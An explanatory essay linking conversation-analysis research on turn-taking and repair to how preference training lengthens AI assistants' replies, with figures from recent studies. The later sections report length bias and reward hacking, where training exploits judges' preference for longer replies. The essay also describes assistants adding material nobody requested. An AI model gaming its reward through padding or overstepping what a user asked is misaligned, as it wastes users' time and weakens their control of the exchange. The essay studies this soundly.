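# How Long Replies from AI Assistants Affect Users' Control of a Conversation

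## Background on turn-taking, repair and preference training

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that people talk to by typing or speaking. Their replies are often many times the length of the messages they answer. One worry is that these long replies take control of the conversation away from the user. Two fields are relevant to this worry: conversation analysis, which uses detailed transcripts of recorded interaction to study how people organise talk, and machine-learning research on how developers train the models.

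In an invented example, someone clearing out a kitchen types "How long does rice keep?" and the assistant answers with 300 words. It says that dry white rice keeps for years in a sealed jar and that brown rice goes rancid much sooner. It adds a list of containers, the signs of weevils, a table of other grains and an offer to plan the whole cupboard. The person wanted to know about last night's leftovers. A friend in the same kitchen would have said "Years, if you seal it," and the person would have replied "No, the cooked stuff" before the friend went any further.

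Spelled out, the worry is a chain of four links:

1. Training rewards favour long replies, so assistants learn to produce them.
2. A long reply removes chances to intervene that the user would have had in a string of short ones.
3. With fewer chances to intervene, the user has less control over the conversation.
4. Having less control over the conversation harms the user's autonomy.

Any of these links could be false even if the others are true. People may prefer long replies for good reasons. The person with the leftovers can glance at the opening line, type "cooked" and lose only five seconds. Many people would also willingly give up control of a conversation about rice. If each of the four links is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the whole chain is about 41 per cent likely (0.8⁴). The worry about control does not depend on the claim about rewards, though, because long replies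 would fill just as much of the screen if they came from a developer's written instructions instead.

### How speakers take turns

The standard account of turn-taking comes from *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974), which is based on audio recordings of natural conversation. The researchers observed that one person almost always talks at a time, and that speakers change with little or no gap or overlap. Yet nobody decides beforehand the order of the turns, how long each will be, or what people will say in them. The researchers wanted to explain how people manage this without anyone directing the conversation.

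A turn is one party's contribution before another party speaks or writes. People build turns out of turn-constructional units, which are words, phrases, clauses or sentences that could each make up a complete turn. Listeners can usually tell roughly what it will take to finish a unit before it ends. The point where the unit could be complete is called a transition-relevance place, and another speaker may take over there. A speaker who gets a turn is initially entitled to only one unit.

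In the recordings, Sacks and colleagues found that next speakers started at these points of possible completion rather than throughout the turn. Overlaps also fit this pattern. In one transcript, a man begins giving his name before the questioner has finished adding a polite "please sir", because the question was already complete without it.

At the first transition-relevance place in a turn, the following rules apply in order:

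- Rule 1a: if the current speaker has selected the next speaker, for instance by putting a question to someone by name, that person has the right and the obligation to speak, and nobody else has.
- Rule 1b: if the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may self-select, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
- Rule 1c: if the current speaker has selected nobody and nobody else starts, the current speaker may continue, but need not.
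- Rule 2: if the current speaker does continue, rules 1a to 1c apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and at each one after that, until someone else takes over.

These rules set a minimum length for a turn but no maximum. A turn becomes long when rule 1c applies repeatedly, which means the other party could have spoken each time but didn't. Even without negotiating a long turn in advance, both sides therefore determine its length. Sacks and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to think the speaker sets a turn's boundaries and others only recognise them.

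The length of turns also depends on the number of people in the conversation. With three or more, a listener who passes up a chance to speak may lose the turn to someone else, so listeners come in early and speakers keep their turns short. With two, the listener can let a chance pass and still be sure of speaking eventually. A chat with an assistant ordinarily has only two participants, so it lacks one of the pressures that keep turns short.

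Turn-taking works differently in a typed chat. Before a model processes a conversation, software converts it into a single stream of text, with markup that labels each message as the user's or the assistant's. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, prints a typical template for this, which raises an error unless user and assistant messages alternate. Once the assistant's turn opens, the model generates text until it produces an end marker. Nearly every sentence in the 300 words about rice ends at what would be a transition-relevance place in speech, but Rule 1b cannot operate there because the user cannot take the turn, unless the interface has a stop button and the user presses it.

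This may not be a loss, because readers, unlike listeners, can skip parts of a reply. The text also stays on the screen, so a user can go back to the second paragraph and object to it without having to remember it. Spoken assistants are closer to the situation that the 1974 rules describe, since speech takes time and the user has to sit through it or talk over it.

### Repair

"No, the cooked stuff" is an example of repair, the practices people use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, chose that word over "correction" because often there is no mistake to correct. A speaker who searches for a name is doing repair, and so is a listener who asks "Where?" about something clear. People also let many real mistakes pass without repair.

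In one of their examples, a speaker says, "Monday, Wednesday, an' Fridays I'm home by one ten." The listener asks, "One ten?" The speaker then changes the answer to two o'clock, since one ten is when the class ends. The two-word question saves a wasted call for anyone who had planned to phone at a quarter past one.

Repair of this kind depends on turn-taking. Listeners generally wait until the current turn is complete and raise the problem in the next one, so a longer turn delays the repair. People also carry on talking without checking after every sentence that they have understood each other. *Repair* (Albert and de Ruiter, 2018) describes them as treating the absence of any sign of misunderstanding as sufficient. This is efficient as long as people have frequent chances to object. Conversation analysts sort repairs into types by who starts them and who completes them, but in every type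 the conversation stops moving forward until the parties have dealt with the trouble.

### Interviews, debates and lectures

Sacks and colleagues place systems for sharing out turns to speak on a line from ordinary conversation, which allocates one turn at a time, to formal debate, where a formula assigns all the turns in advance to the sides for and against. Meetings fall somewhere between, because the chair has the right to speak first and again after every other speaker, and can use those turns to choose who goes next.

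In an interview, the parties know beforehand that one of them will ask questions and the other will answer. David Greatbatch, a sociologist who studied British news interviews, found that this constraint produces many of the systematic differences between news interviews and everyday talk. A lecture restricts turns further, giving one person nearly all the time and typically saving the audience's questions for the end.

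Turns get longer as more of the speaking order is set in advance. Ten minutes is a long turn at a dinner table but a short one in a lecture hall. Whether a 300-word reply is too long therefore depends partly on what kind of exchange the user thinks they are having. Someone who asks an assistant to explain inflation may want something like a short lecture, while the person with the leftover rice wanted a conversation. The chat format does not settle this, because it fixes the order of turns but not their length or content.

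There is also some dispute about whether conversation should be the standard for judging other kinds of talk. The 1974 paper treats it as probably the basic form, with debates and ceremonies as transformations of it. Schegloff (1999), in *Discourse, pragmatics, conversation, analysis*, acknowledges that others have questioned whether ordinary conversation is distinctive or fundamental. Departing from the rules of conversation is therefore not a fault in itself, and someone who thinks long replies do harm has to show that they do.

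### Preference training

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues the text it is given. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers first fine-tune it on example questions and answers so that it responds instead. Preference training then trains the model to produce replies that human or AI judges prefer when they compare alternatives.

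In the first step of preference training, the model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. Judges can also rank a larger batch of replies, which developers then split into pairs. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, people ranked four to nine replies per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

The second step is to fit a reward model, a model that predicts those preferences and scores replies during training. It is usually a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

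P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here A and B are two replies to the same prompt, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a judge picks A. The reward model gives the replies scores r_A and r_B. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718, turns the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 for reply A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same number to every score would not change the probability, because only the difference matters.

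Fitting means adjusting the reward model until its predictions match the judges' choices as well as possible. For each pair, the training procedure computes a penalty, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where r_chosen and r_rejected are the scores of the replies the judge chose and rejected. If the chosen reply leads by 2, the penalty is about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the penalty is about 2.13, and the procedure makes a large adjustment toward scoring the chosen reply higher. Judges need not give reasons, and the reward model learns whatever features of the text predict their choices. Length can be one of those features. Researchers use the term "length bias" when a reward model scores a longer reply higher although the extra text adds no value.

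In the third step, developers optimise the assistant against the reward model. The assistant replies to new prompts, the reward model scores the replies, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The procedure maximises the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π is the assistant in training, and π_ref is the copy of it from before this step. KL measures how much the two differ in the replies they tend to give, and β sets the weight of this penalty, which keeps the assistant from changing too much. Some developers use a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model.

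Lambert stresses that the score usually applies to the complete reply and that training usually treats one prompt and one reply as the whole episode. The next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the assistant's last reply. Developers can model several turns together, but the standard set-up does not. If a real user would have interrupted after the first sentence about rice, the standard set-up does not record that, although a judge can still mark the reply down for rambling.

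*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the formula can only express preferences that fit on a single scale and are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose most judges pick A over B because it is shorter, B over C because it is more accurate, and C over A because it covers more ground. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. Preferences about length could easily form such cycles, since how much text is welcome depends on who is asking and why.

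Preference training is only one of the methods developers use. According to Lambert, by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and the companies have not published full details. Any of these stages could be why a current assistant gives a long reply.

### Floor share, control, agency and autonomy

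It is easy to confuse how much the assistant says with who controls the conversation, and control of the conversation with the user's freedom of thought. Four terms help distinguish these ideas.

The floor is the recognised right to speak at a given moment, and floor share is one party's fraction of the speaking time or, in text, of the words. In the exchange about rice, the user wrote 5 of the 305 words, a floor share of under 2 per cent. Some researchers have come close to treating floor share as a measure of power. Robert Bales, who studied small groups, wrote in 1970 that "to take up time speaking in a small group is to exercise power". Sacks and colleagues quote the passage and urge caution. In a group, whoever spoke just before the current speaker tends to speak next, partly because questions like "What?" hand the turn straight back. A few people can therefore get many of the turns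 simply because of how turn-taking works. In a chat with an assistant, the two sides strictly alternate, so each gets about half the turns and only the length of those turns can differ.

Conversational control is influence over how a conversation proceeds, including its topic, pace, corrections and ending. The participant who says less can have this control. For example, a news interviewer may talk for a fifth of the programme and still decide its topic.

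A man choosing between two pension plans with an assistant's help might write 60 words over four messages, about 3 per cent of the total, while the assistant writes 1,800. He would still have most of the control if he picked each topic, told the assistant to drop the section on tax, and stopped when he had heard enough.

Suppose a user lets the assistant choose the topics because he does not know what to ask. He exercises very little control. But if he could take over at any point by typing a sentence, he keeps his conversational agency, the ability to exercise control when he wants to. He would lose some of it if he typed "only the fees, please" and received another 500 words on everything.

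Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to form their own judgements and act on them, in and beyond the conversation. It differs from control of the conversation. A man choosing between two pension plans could steer every turn and still sign up for whichever plan the assistant named, without knowing what was wrong with the other. Someone who listened to an hour's public lecture on pensions, with no say in what it covered, might go home much better able to choose.

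## How people grant long turns and what a chatbot changes

In ordinary conversation, a speaker is entitled to one unit of talk at a time, so anyone who wants to tell a story has to arrange for a longer turn. Conversation analysts have studied how people do this, mostly with stories and jokes. A 300-word reply from an assistant raises the same practical problem, because one party will produce many sentences in a row while the other waits.

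### Asking for a long turn

The simplest way to get a long turn is to ask for it. Sacks's *An Analysis of the Course of a Joke's Telling in Conversation* (1974) examines a recording in which a teenager he calls Ken wants to tell the rest of his group a joke. Ken begins, "You wanna hear muh-eh my sister told me a story last night." Roger replies, "I don't wanna hear it. But if you must."

Sacks calls this opening a story preface. At its shortest it takes two turns, an offer to tell something and an acceptance. By naming his sister in the offer, Ken lets the others work out whether they already know the joke, and by saying "last night" he presents it as news. A teller may also describe what is coming, as "something wonderful" or "a really odd thing", which helps listeners judge what reaction the teller wants and when to give it. Making an offer also risks resistance or interruption. Roger makes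 his reluctance plain while letting Ken go ahead, and a third boy, Al, uses the opening to tell his own riddle before Ken can start.

Once listeners have accepted the story, the teller no longer has to leave places for other people to talk, so listeners who want to speak have to interrupt. Sacks found that in this recording they did so very close to the ends of sentences, to deal with things they had not understood. Listeners therefore keep the right to repair misunderstandings while someone tells a story. When Roger says "Drag that by again", Ken repeats the set-up.

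People can also get a long turn without a preface. Mandelbaum's *Storytelling in Conversation* (2013) analyses a dinner at which two couples are discussing a bill they might have got out of paying the night before. One of the men, Michael, mentions his father and names a hamburger restaurant. Another guest says "Yeah?", nobody speaks for three-tenths of a second, and Michael goes on to tell a story about a fly in a cup of coffee. Mandelbaum treats the short gap as evidence that the others expect him to continue. Listeners sometimes ask for the story themselves. In another of her examples, Nancy is going to see a play that Hyla already knows, so Nancy asks what it is about and Hyla tells her. Typing a question to an assistant is most like the second example, because the long turn answers a request.

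### How "uh huh" keeps a long turn going

In *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* (1982), Schegloff argued that listeners keep giving a speaker permission to continue throughout a long turn. He described such a turn as "an ongoing accomplishment, rather than a pact signed at the beginning".

When a speaker finishes a sentence and someone else could start, listeners often say "uh huh" or "mm hm", or nod, to let the speaker go on. Schegloff called these responses continuers. By using one, the listener shows that they take the speaker to be in the middle of something, and passes up the chance to say anything longer. In one of his recordings, a caller to a radio phone-in says, "I wanna ask you something," and then, "I wrote a letter." The host says, "Mh hm." The caller adds, "T'the governor," and gets another "Mh hm." The host takes a full turn, saying "Yes," only when the caller asks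 whether the governor will answer.

A listener who says "uh huh" also passes up a chance to start repair by asking something like "Who?" or "What?". Almost any sentence can cause trouble, so the listener nearly always has this chance, and passing it up suggests they had no trouble. Schegloff points out that the listener is only claiming to have understood, and people who relied on that claim have sometimes regretted it.

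A continuer does, however, show that the listener thinks the story is unfinished. Another caller finishes his story with a judge declaring a contract void, and the host says "Mhhm". The caller can tell from this that the host has missed the point, and immediately explains that the ruling might help a woman who rang the programme earlier.

Listeners can also change what the speaker says. A third caller acts out hailing a cab, including the dialogue, and the host says only "Mm hm". She then interrupts the story to tell him that she is waving her arm right now, in her living room. He laughs, and she goes back to the story. Someone who read only her words would not know why she interrupted it.

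### Holding a turn without holding the floor

A host who says "mm hm" is speaking, but few people would say he has taken the floor. *Who's got the floor?* (Edelsky, 1981) distinguishes between speaking and having the floor in a study of five informal committee meetings. Edelsky set out to look for differences between the talk of men and women, but in many stretches of the recordings she could not identify a single person who held the floor, and the floor became her main subject.

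Edelsky distinguished the floor from a turn using the participants' own sense of what was going on rather than technical criteria. She found two kinds of floor. In one, a single person develops the talk while others attend. In the other, several people build it together, either because they are thinking along the same lines or because the meeting has turned into a free-for-all. Men took more and longer turns than women when one person had the floor, but those differences disappeared when the floor was shared.

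Herring (2010), in *Who's Got the Floor in Computer-Mediated Conversation?*, applied the idea to typed messages. Some early writers on internet discussion had argued that posting a message gives its author the floor, since nobody can interrupt it. Herring replied that people delete many messages unread and abandon others partway. In her view, we can know that a message held the floor only if someone later refers to what it said or otherwise shows they took it in.

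Her evidence came from academic mailing lists of the early 1990s, where many messages competed for attention. A person using an assistant has only one reply to look at, but can stop reading it partway through as easily as an email. If the person with the leftover rice reads one line and types "cooked", the other 290 or so words were part of a turn but barely had the floor. An assistant's share of the floor, counted in words, can therefore be far higher than its share of the user's attention. More formal measures of dominance have the same problem.

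### What changes in a text chat

A 20-sentence reply has 19 sentence endings before the last one. Whether the reply arrives whole or streams onto the screen as the model generates it, generation does not pause at any of those endings for the user's reaction. In a text chat, the user in effect agrees to the whole turn at the start. If the user frowns at the third sentence, the remaining 17 do not change.

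A speaker can draw conclusions from a listener's silence because the listener could have spoken. But a user's silence while a chatbot's reply streams doesn't show that the user wants it to continue or has understood it.

Some replies contain something like a preface. "Here are five things to consider" resembles "first of all", which Schegloff lists among the ways speakers announce that they will need more than one sentence. He adds that this works only if the listeners honour the announcement by holding back. In a text chat the reader has no such choice, and all five things will follow. The announcement still helps the reader decide what to skip, as a table of contents does.

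Besides being able to skip and reread, a chatbot user has more control over turns than a listener does. Someone listening to a story has to watch for its end, and in a group may then have to compete for the next turn. In a chat, the next turn belongs to the user, who can take it right away or hours later. The user can also press a stop button without being rude, whereas it is hard to interrupt a friend halfway through a story without giving offence.

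The number of missed chances to speak at the end of a sentence is therefore a poor measure of what a user loses. Suppose the user skims a 20-sentence reply in ten seconds and then objects to the third sentence. The objection comes ten seconds late, and the 17 sentences after the third may be useless. That loss is real, but much smaller than 19 missed chances to speak suggests. The user loses more if they feel obliged to read everything closely, or if the later sentences build on the mistake in ways that are hard to correct.

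### Whether a typed reply is a turn or a document

A more basic objection to this counting is that a typed reply is a document the user requested, and people don't expect a letter or a recipe to stop for comments. Schegloff allowed that written stories, memoranda and legal documents might seem better suited to analysis as the work of a single mind. If assistants' replies belong with these, comparing them to storytelling in conversation is a mistake.

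The objection is right for some replies. Suppose a teacher types, "Write an 800-word essay on the revolutions of 1848 for my evening class." The reply will run to perhaps 40 sentences without a pause for her input, and she would be annoyed if it paused after any of them. She asked for a text to use elsewhere, specified its length, and will judge it when it is finished. Her request grants a long turn more explicitly than Nancy's question about the play did.

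Suppose a man types, "Next door's dog barked all night again." The chatbot replies with 250 words on why dogs bark, where to buy earplugs and how to complain to the council, followed by a draft letter to the neighbour. He did not ask for the letter. A friend would have said "Oh no, again?" and found out from the answer whether he wanted help or just sympathy.

Most prompts fall somewhere between these two. A user who asks "How long does rice keep?" wants an answer but doesn't say how long it should be. Even a clear order covers only what the user asked for. If the chatbot follows the teacher's essay with two paragraphs proposing a quiz and a set of slides, it has gone beyond what she granted, just as Ken would have if he had told his friends more than one joke.

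Expecting a long reply is different from asking for one. A defender of the document view could argue that anyone who has used an assistant for months and still types a remark about the dog has accepted a long reply in advance. The argument has some merit, since the man could have added "no advice, please". But someone can ask a talkative uncle for the time, knowing he may talk at length, and want only the time.

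The objection therefore holds for texts that users request, but not for replies to remarks and short questions, where the user has shown no sign of wanting a document. A fair count of missed chances to speak would leave out the requested texts.

### How much each side writes

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected chats from 1,058 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chatted with one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, about two everyday tasks they chose. The median prompt was 13 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and replies ran to about 561 tokens, which gives the user a floor share of a little over 2 per cent.

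The median conversation had eight messages, counting both sides. At typical message lengths, that comes to about 50 tokens from the user and more than 2,200 from the assistant. Participants had ten minutes for each task and spent some of that time writing private notes about their thoughts, so few can have read every reply closely. The time limit may also have kept their prompts short, so these figures are not a reliable guide to how people write outside a paid study.

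Jin and colleagues compared their chats with two large, older collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which other researchers published in 2023 and 2024. The pattern there was different. Conversations with only one prompt and one reply made up over 60 per cent of WildChat and 67 per cent of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some of these users will have got what they wanted and others will have given up, but message counts don't distinguish between them. Where the user was simply finished, a long reply cannot have taken away much control over the rest of the conversation, because the user had no need to continue it.

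Developers can also make an assistant write far less. For *Having Lunch Now* (2026), Abbas, Wohn and colleagues built a planning agent called PITCH on OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran it for two weeks in October 2024 with 12 graduate students. It asked them about their plans each morning and their progress each evening. The agent was too wordy in early tests, so the researchers limited it to 30 words per message. Its messages averaged 24 words and the students' averaged 9. The agent also sent more messages, 1,758 to the students' 1,423, so the students wrote about 23 per cent of all the words.

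That is ten times the users' share in ThoughtTrace, but it does not mean the students had ten times the control. PITCH started every conversation, at a time the student had chosen, and its instructions set the goal. The students did not always go along, and leaving one of PITCH's messages unanswered was among the most common things they did. Abbas and colleagues also list taking turns too early among the agent's faults, so limiting the length of its messages did not fix their timing.

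### German learners with a classmate and with a voice model

Length should matter more in speech, where the user cannot skim. *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same 78 students talked to a person and to a voice model. The students were in their second or third year of German at two universities in Belgium and two in the United States.

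Each student did a spot-the-difference task in German twice, once with a classmate and once with OpenAI's gpt-realtime, a model that takes in and produces speech directly. The student and the partner had slightly different pictures of rooms in a haunted house and had to find the differences by talking. Of the 78 students, 46 began with the classmate and 32 with the model. After trying the system out, the researchers instructed the model to speak informally, keep its turns to one or two sentences, give the learner time to respond and praise sparingly.

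The averages came out as follows:

| Measure | With a classmate | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the conversation | 764 seconds | 608 seconds |
| Number of turns the learner took | 66.5 | 22.2 |
| Length of a learner's turn | 7.7 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
| Words in a learner's turn | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| Learner's floor share, by time | 48% | 37% |
| Delay before the learner began to speak | 0.32 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
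| Part of the learner's turn spent pausing | 15% | 12% |

Differences this large would very rarely arise by chance alone (p < 0.001 for each row), and the three turn-taking measures (floor share, delay and pausing) moved in the same direction at all four universities. Floor share is a fraction of the whole session, so the other 63 per cent with the AI includes silence as well as the model's speech. With a classmate, 48 per cent is about as high as the average could go, because both members of each pair were in the study and could not both have talked for more than half the time without talking over each other.

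The number of learner turns fell much more sharply than learners' share of speaking time, which dropped 11 percentage points. This was partly because the conversations with the AI were shorter, but the rate fell too, from about 5.2 learner turns a minute with a classmate to 2.2 with the model. The lower rate looks more important for control than the lost speaking time, since every new turn is a chance to object or go back to something. Learners partly made up for having fewer turns by saying more in each one. Scheinberg and colleagues compare the result to a monologue with support.

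A rough calculation shows how a model limited to one or two sentences per turn could have taken so much of the time. If learners spoke for 37 per cent of 608 seconds, that left about 380 seconds, or 17 seconds for each of the model's turns, including the gaps. Two long sentences can fill most of that. The classmates' turns were about 12 words long, so a model that kept to its limit could easily have talked more than they did.

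The learners benefited from listening. They were more likely to reuse a grammatical pattern in the seconds after hearing it if it came from the AI, even after the researchers adjusted for how much more the AI said. Three-quarters of those who answered the attitude questions both before and after felt more positive about AI by the end.

Among the 55 learners who completed both surveys, floor share with the AI did not predict satisfaction. Learners who held the floor more were slightly less satisfied, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (coefficient −0.95, standard error 0.92). A sample of 55 could also have missed a modest effect. Nor does satisfaction measure control, since a nervous student may be happy to let the AI talk.

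It is hard to say how much of this was due to the partner being a machine. All the participants were speaking a second language, and they might have interrupted more readily in their first. Their classmates were learners too, whereas the model was fluent, and a fluent human might also have talked more than half the time. The classmates met face to face or on Zoom, while the conversations with the AI ran through a web application with audio input, so the learners had no nods or glances to guide them. The model worked from written descriptions of the rooms, which are easy to recite, because it made too many mistakes with the pictures. Finally, the floor shares exclude 15 conversations with the AI and 6 with classmates because the learner took fewer than eight turns.

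The system treated 200 milliseconds of silence as the end of the learner's turn, while the researchers counted a gap as a pause only if it lasted at least 300 milliseconds. Any pause in their figures was therefore long enough for the model to start speaking. A student searching for the right case ending could have been interrupted in the middle of a phrase. This might be one reason why learners' turns with the AI contained fewer pauses, and why the learners who paused most were the least satisfied. Scheinberg and colleagues take the pauses as a sign that the learner was finding it hard to plan what to say, which is also plausible. The 200-millisecond threshold cannot explain why the learners' turns grew longer, because cutting people off would have made them shorter.

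### How voice systems decide when to speak

Voice systems commonly decide when to talk by waiting for a silence. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied how people experience this. They analysed videos of museum visitors with a robot called Pepper in 2022, and of people using ChatGPT's advanced voice mode in 2025 while playing cards or reading the newspaper at home. OpenAI has not disclosed how that mode times its turns, but Rudaz and colleagues infer from its developer documentation that it relied on silence.

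A system of this kind cannot distinguish "uh huh" from an attempt to take over. It stops talking when it detects speech, and it replies when the speech ends. An "uh huh" that would encourage a human storyteller to continue can therefore stop the system or trigger a new reply. Users can easily interrupt such a system, but they have no way to tell it to go on. Rudaz and colleagues found that people adjusted how they talked because anything they said might trigger a response.

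Newer "full-duplex" models listen while they speak, which should let them treat "uh huh" differently from "stop". *FLEXI* (2025), a set of tests for such models, found that users' acknowledgements almost never interrupted the output. However, a model could also get this result simply because it is hard to interrupt. In the same tests, the open-source models handled real interruptions much worse than the commercial one did.

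*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests separately whether a model keeps talking through speech that does not call for it to stop, and whether it falls silent when the user does interrupt. It also tests what the model does next. After an interruption, for instance, the model has to stay silent while the user is still talking, and then give an answer that takes account of what the user said. The 4,691 test items come from casual talk, meetings, customer service and interviews, and just over half derive from recordings of real conversations. Only ten of the 14 models tested, including GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, could take the live tests of stopping and continuing to talk. The models' performance was uneven across actions. They were also weak at following through after the first response, and adapted little to the different customs of settings such as interviews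 and chats.

A user may also say nothing. *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) tests what models do when the user stays silent for 100 seconds after the model's first answer. Two models, MiniCPM-o and Freeze-Omni, did not speak again. In one example, a model that the researchers had trained with reinforcement learning started speaking nine times. The researchers sorted what the models said into types, including offers of further help and repeats of earlier lines. They call another type the imagined reply because it opens with something like "You're welcome" or "That's a great question" when the user has not spoken. The 1974 rules let a speaker carry on when nobody else starts, but an imagined reply responds to a turn that the user never took.

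## How reward signals make replies longer

Preference training can make an assistant's replies much longer even when judges only slightly prefer longer ones, because it adjusts the assistant toward whatever scores highest.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a reward model scores each reply as

r = q + βL

Here q is the quality of the reply, L is its length in tokens, and β is the number of points added per token, regardless of content. Quality already includes any useful information in the extra text, so βL represents only length bias.

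If β were 0.002, an invented value, and one of two equally good replies to the question about rice were 200 tokens longer, the longer reply would score 0.4 points more. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that lead into a win rate of σ(0.4), or about 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from an unbiased judge. Over 20 comparisons, the bias would add about two wins, which someone checking the judges' work could easily miss.

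Training then raises the assistant's scores while a penalty keeps it close to the model it started from. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution to this trade-off:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / η)

The left side is the probability that the trained assistant gives reply y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before this training, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The penalty's weight is written η because β already stands for the length bias. If η = 0.1, a lead of 0.4 points multiplies the longer reply's odds against the shorter one by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55. A model that wrote the two equally often before this training would now write the longer one about 98 times out of 100.

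The same formula gives the effect on average length. Suppose that lengths before training follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s = 100 tokens and are unrelated to quality. Multiplying that curve by exp(βL/η) keeps its shape and moves it to the right by βs²/η. With β = 0.002 and η = 0.1, the shift is 0.002 × 100² / 0.1 = 200 tokens, so an assistant that averaged 300 tokens before training would average 500 afterward.

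The increase depends on the penalty and the starting model as well as the judges. A penalty four times as heavy would cut the increase to 50 tokens, and so would a starting model whose replies varied half as much in length. Real training stops before it reaches the optimum, and real reply lengths don't follow an exact bell curve, so the example can't predict how much longer a particular assistant's replies will get.

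Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer an explanation for why β would be above zero. People find complex answers hard to assess and may take length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model then has to combine accuracy, relevance, brevity and other qualities into one number, and length is much easier to detect than the right amount of brevity. Wang and colleagues also describe research in which reward models that grade each step of a model's reasoning gave longer steps higher scores, although the logic was the same.

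### Evidence from 2023 and 2024

By 2023 several research teams had noticed that replies grew longer during preference training, and had mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the growth in *A Long Way to Go*, using Llama-7B, a small open model. Average reply length rose from 100 to 230 tokens when they trained the model on web questions with human ratings, from 203 to 257 on technical questions with upvote rankings, and from 59 to 94 on dialogues with machine-made preferences.

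In one study, researchers separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting replies into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing reward scores before and after training within each bin. For web questions, only 2 per cent of the improvement in score remained, and the rest came from replies getting longer. The share that remained was 27 per cent for dialogues and 53 per cent for technical questions, where replies were already close to the length limit before training.

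Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored replies only on length. A reply got the highest score at a target length, 156 tokens for the web questions, and a lower score the further it was from that target. AI judges preferred replies from the model trained with this formula to the original model's replies 56 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for training with the reward model. In the other two settings, the formula did one percentage point better than the reward model.

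Training towards a target length must have changed the content of the replies as well as their length. The length formula produced web answers of only 118 tokens on average, about half as long as those produced with the real reward model, and they won almost as often. Picking the longest of eight replies from the original model gave 141 tokens on average, but those replies won just 48 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target with more descriptive answers. Their AI judges may also have had a length bias.

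In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI judges favor longer answers, since developers were starting to use them in place of human raters. They had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative-writing prompts. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. The longer answers could have been better, so the researchers also compared GPT-4's choices with people's choices in a public set of rated conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer and often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one. On a scale based on that gap, where zero means no bias, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. The human raters also tended to favor longer answers, but the AI judges did so more strongly.

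*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found that direct preference optimisation also makes replies longer, even though it has no separate reward model. In one dialogue dataset, the preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The trained model's replies were about twice as long as either. Replies were also longer when the penalty for differing from the original model was lighter, as the formula for the average shift predicts.

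The training method itself may be part of the cause. Direct preference optimization uses the probability of a whole reply, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so length affects the calculation regardless of what the judges prefer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that this makes the training sensitive to length, and reports that models trained with a corrected version wrote 10 to 40 per cent less and performed better.

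### Reward models in 2026

Developers have since trained some reward models on data selected to remove the preference for long replies, but training can still make replies much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two open models from the Qwen3 family on prompts from real chats. They compared ordinary reinforcement learning with their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which reduces the reward for a reply that is long compared with other replies to the same prompt. Both benchmarks in the table use an AI judge.

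| Model and benchmark | Before training | Ordinary training | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171 tokens) | 90.6 (2,343 tokens) | 92.8 (1,178 tokens) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778 tokens) | 53.5 (1,670 tokens) | 55.8 (765 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139 tokens) | 85.8 (2,374 tokens) | 85.9 (1,377 tokens) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737 tokens) | 33.9 (1,993 tokens) | 44.1 (859 tokens) |

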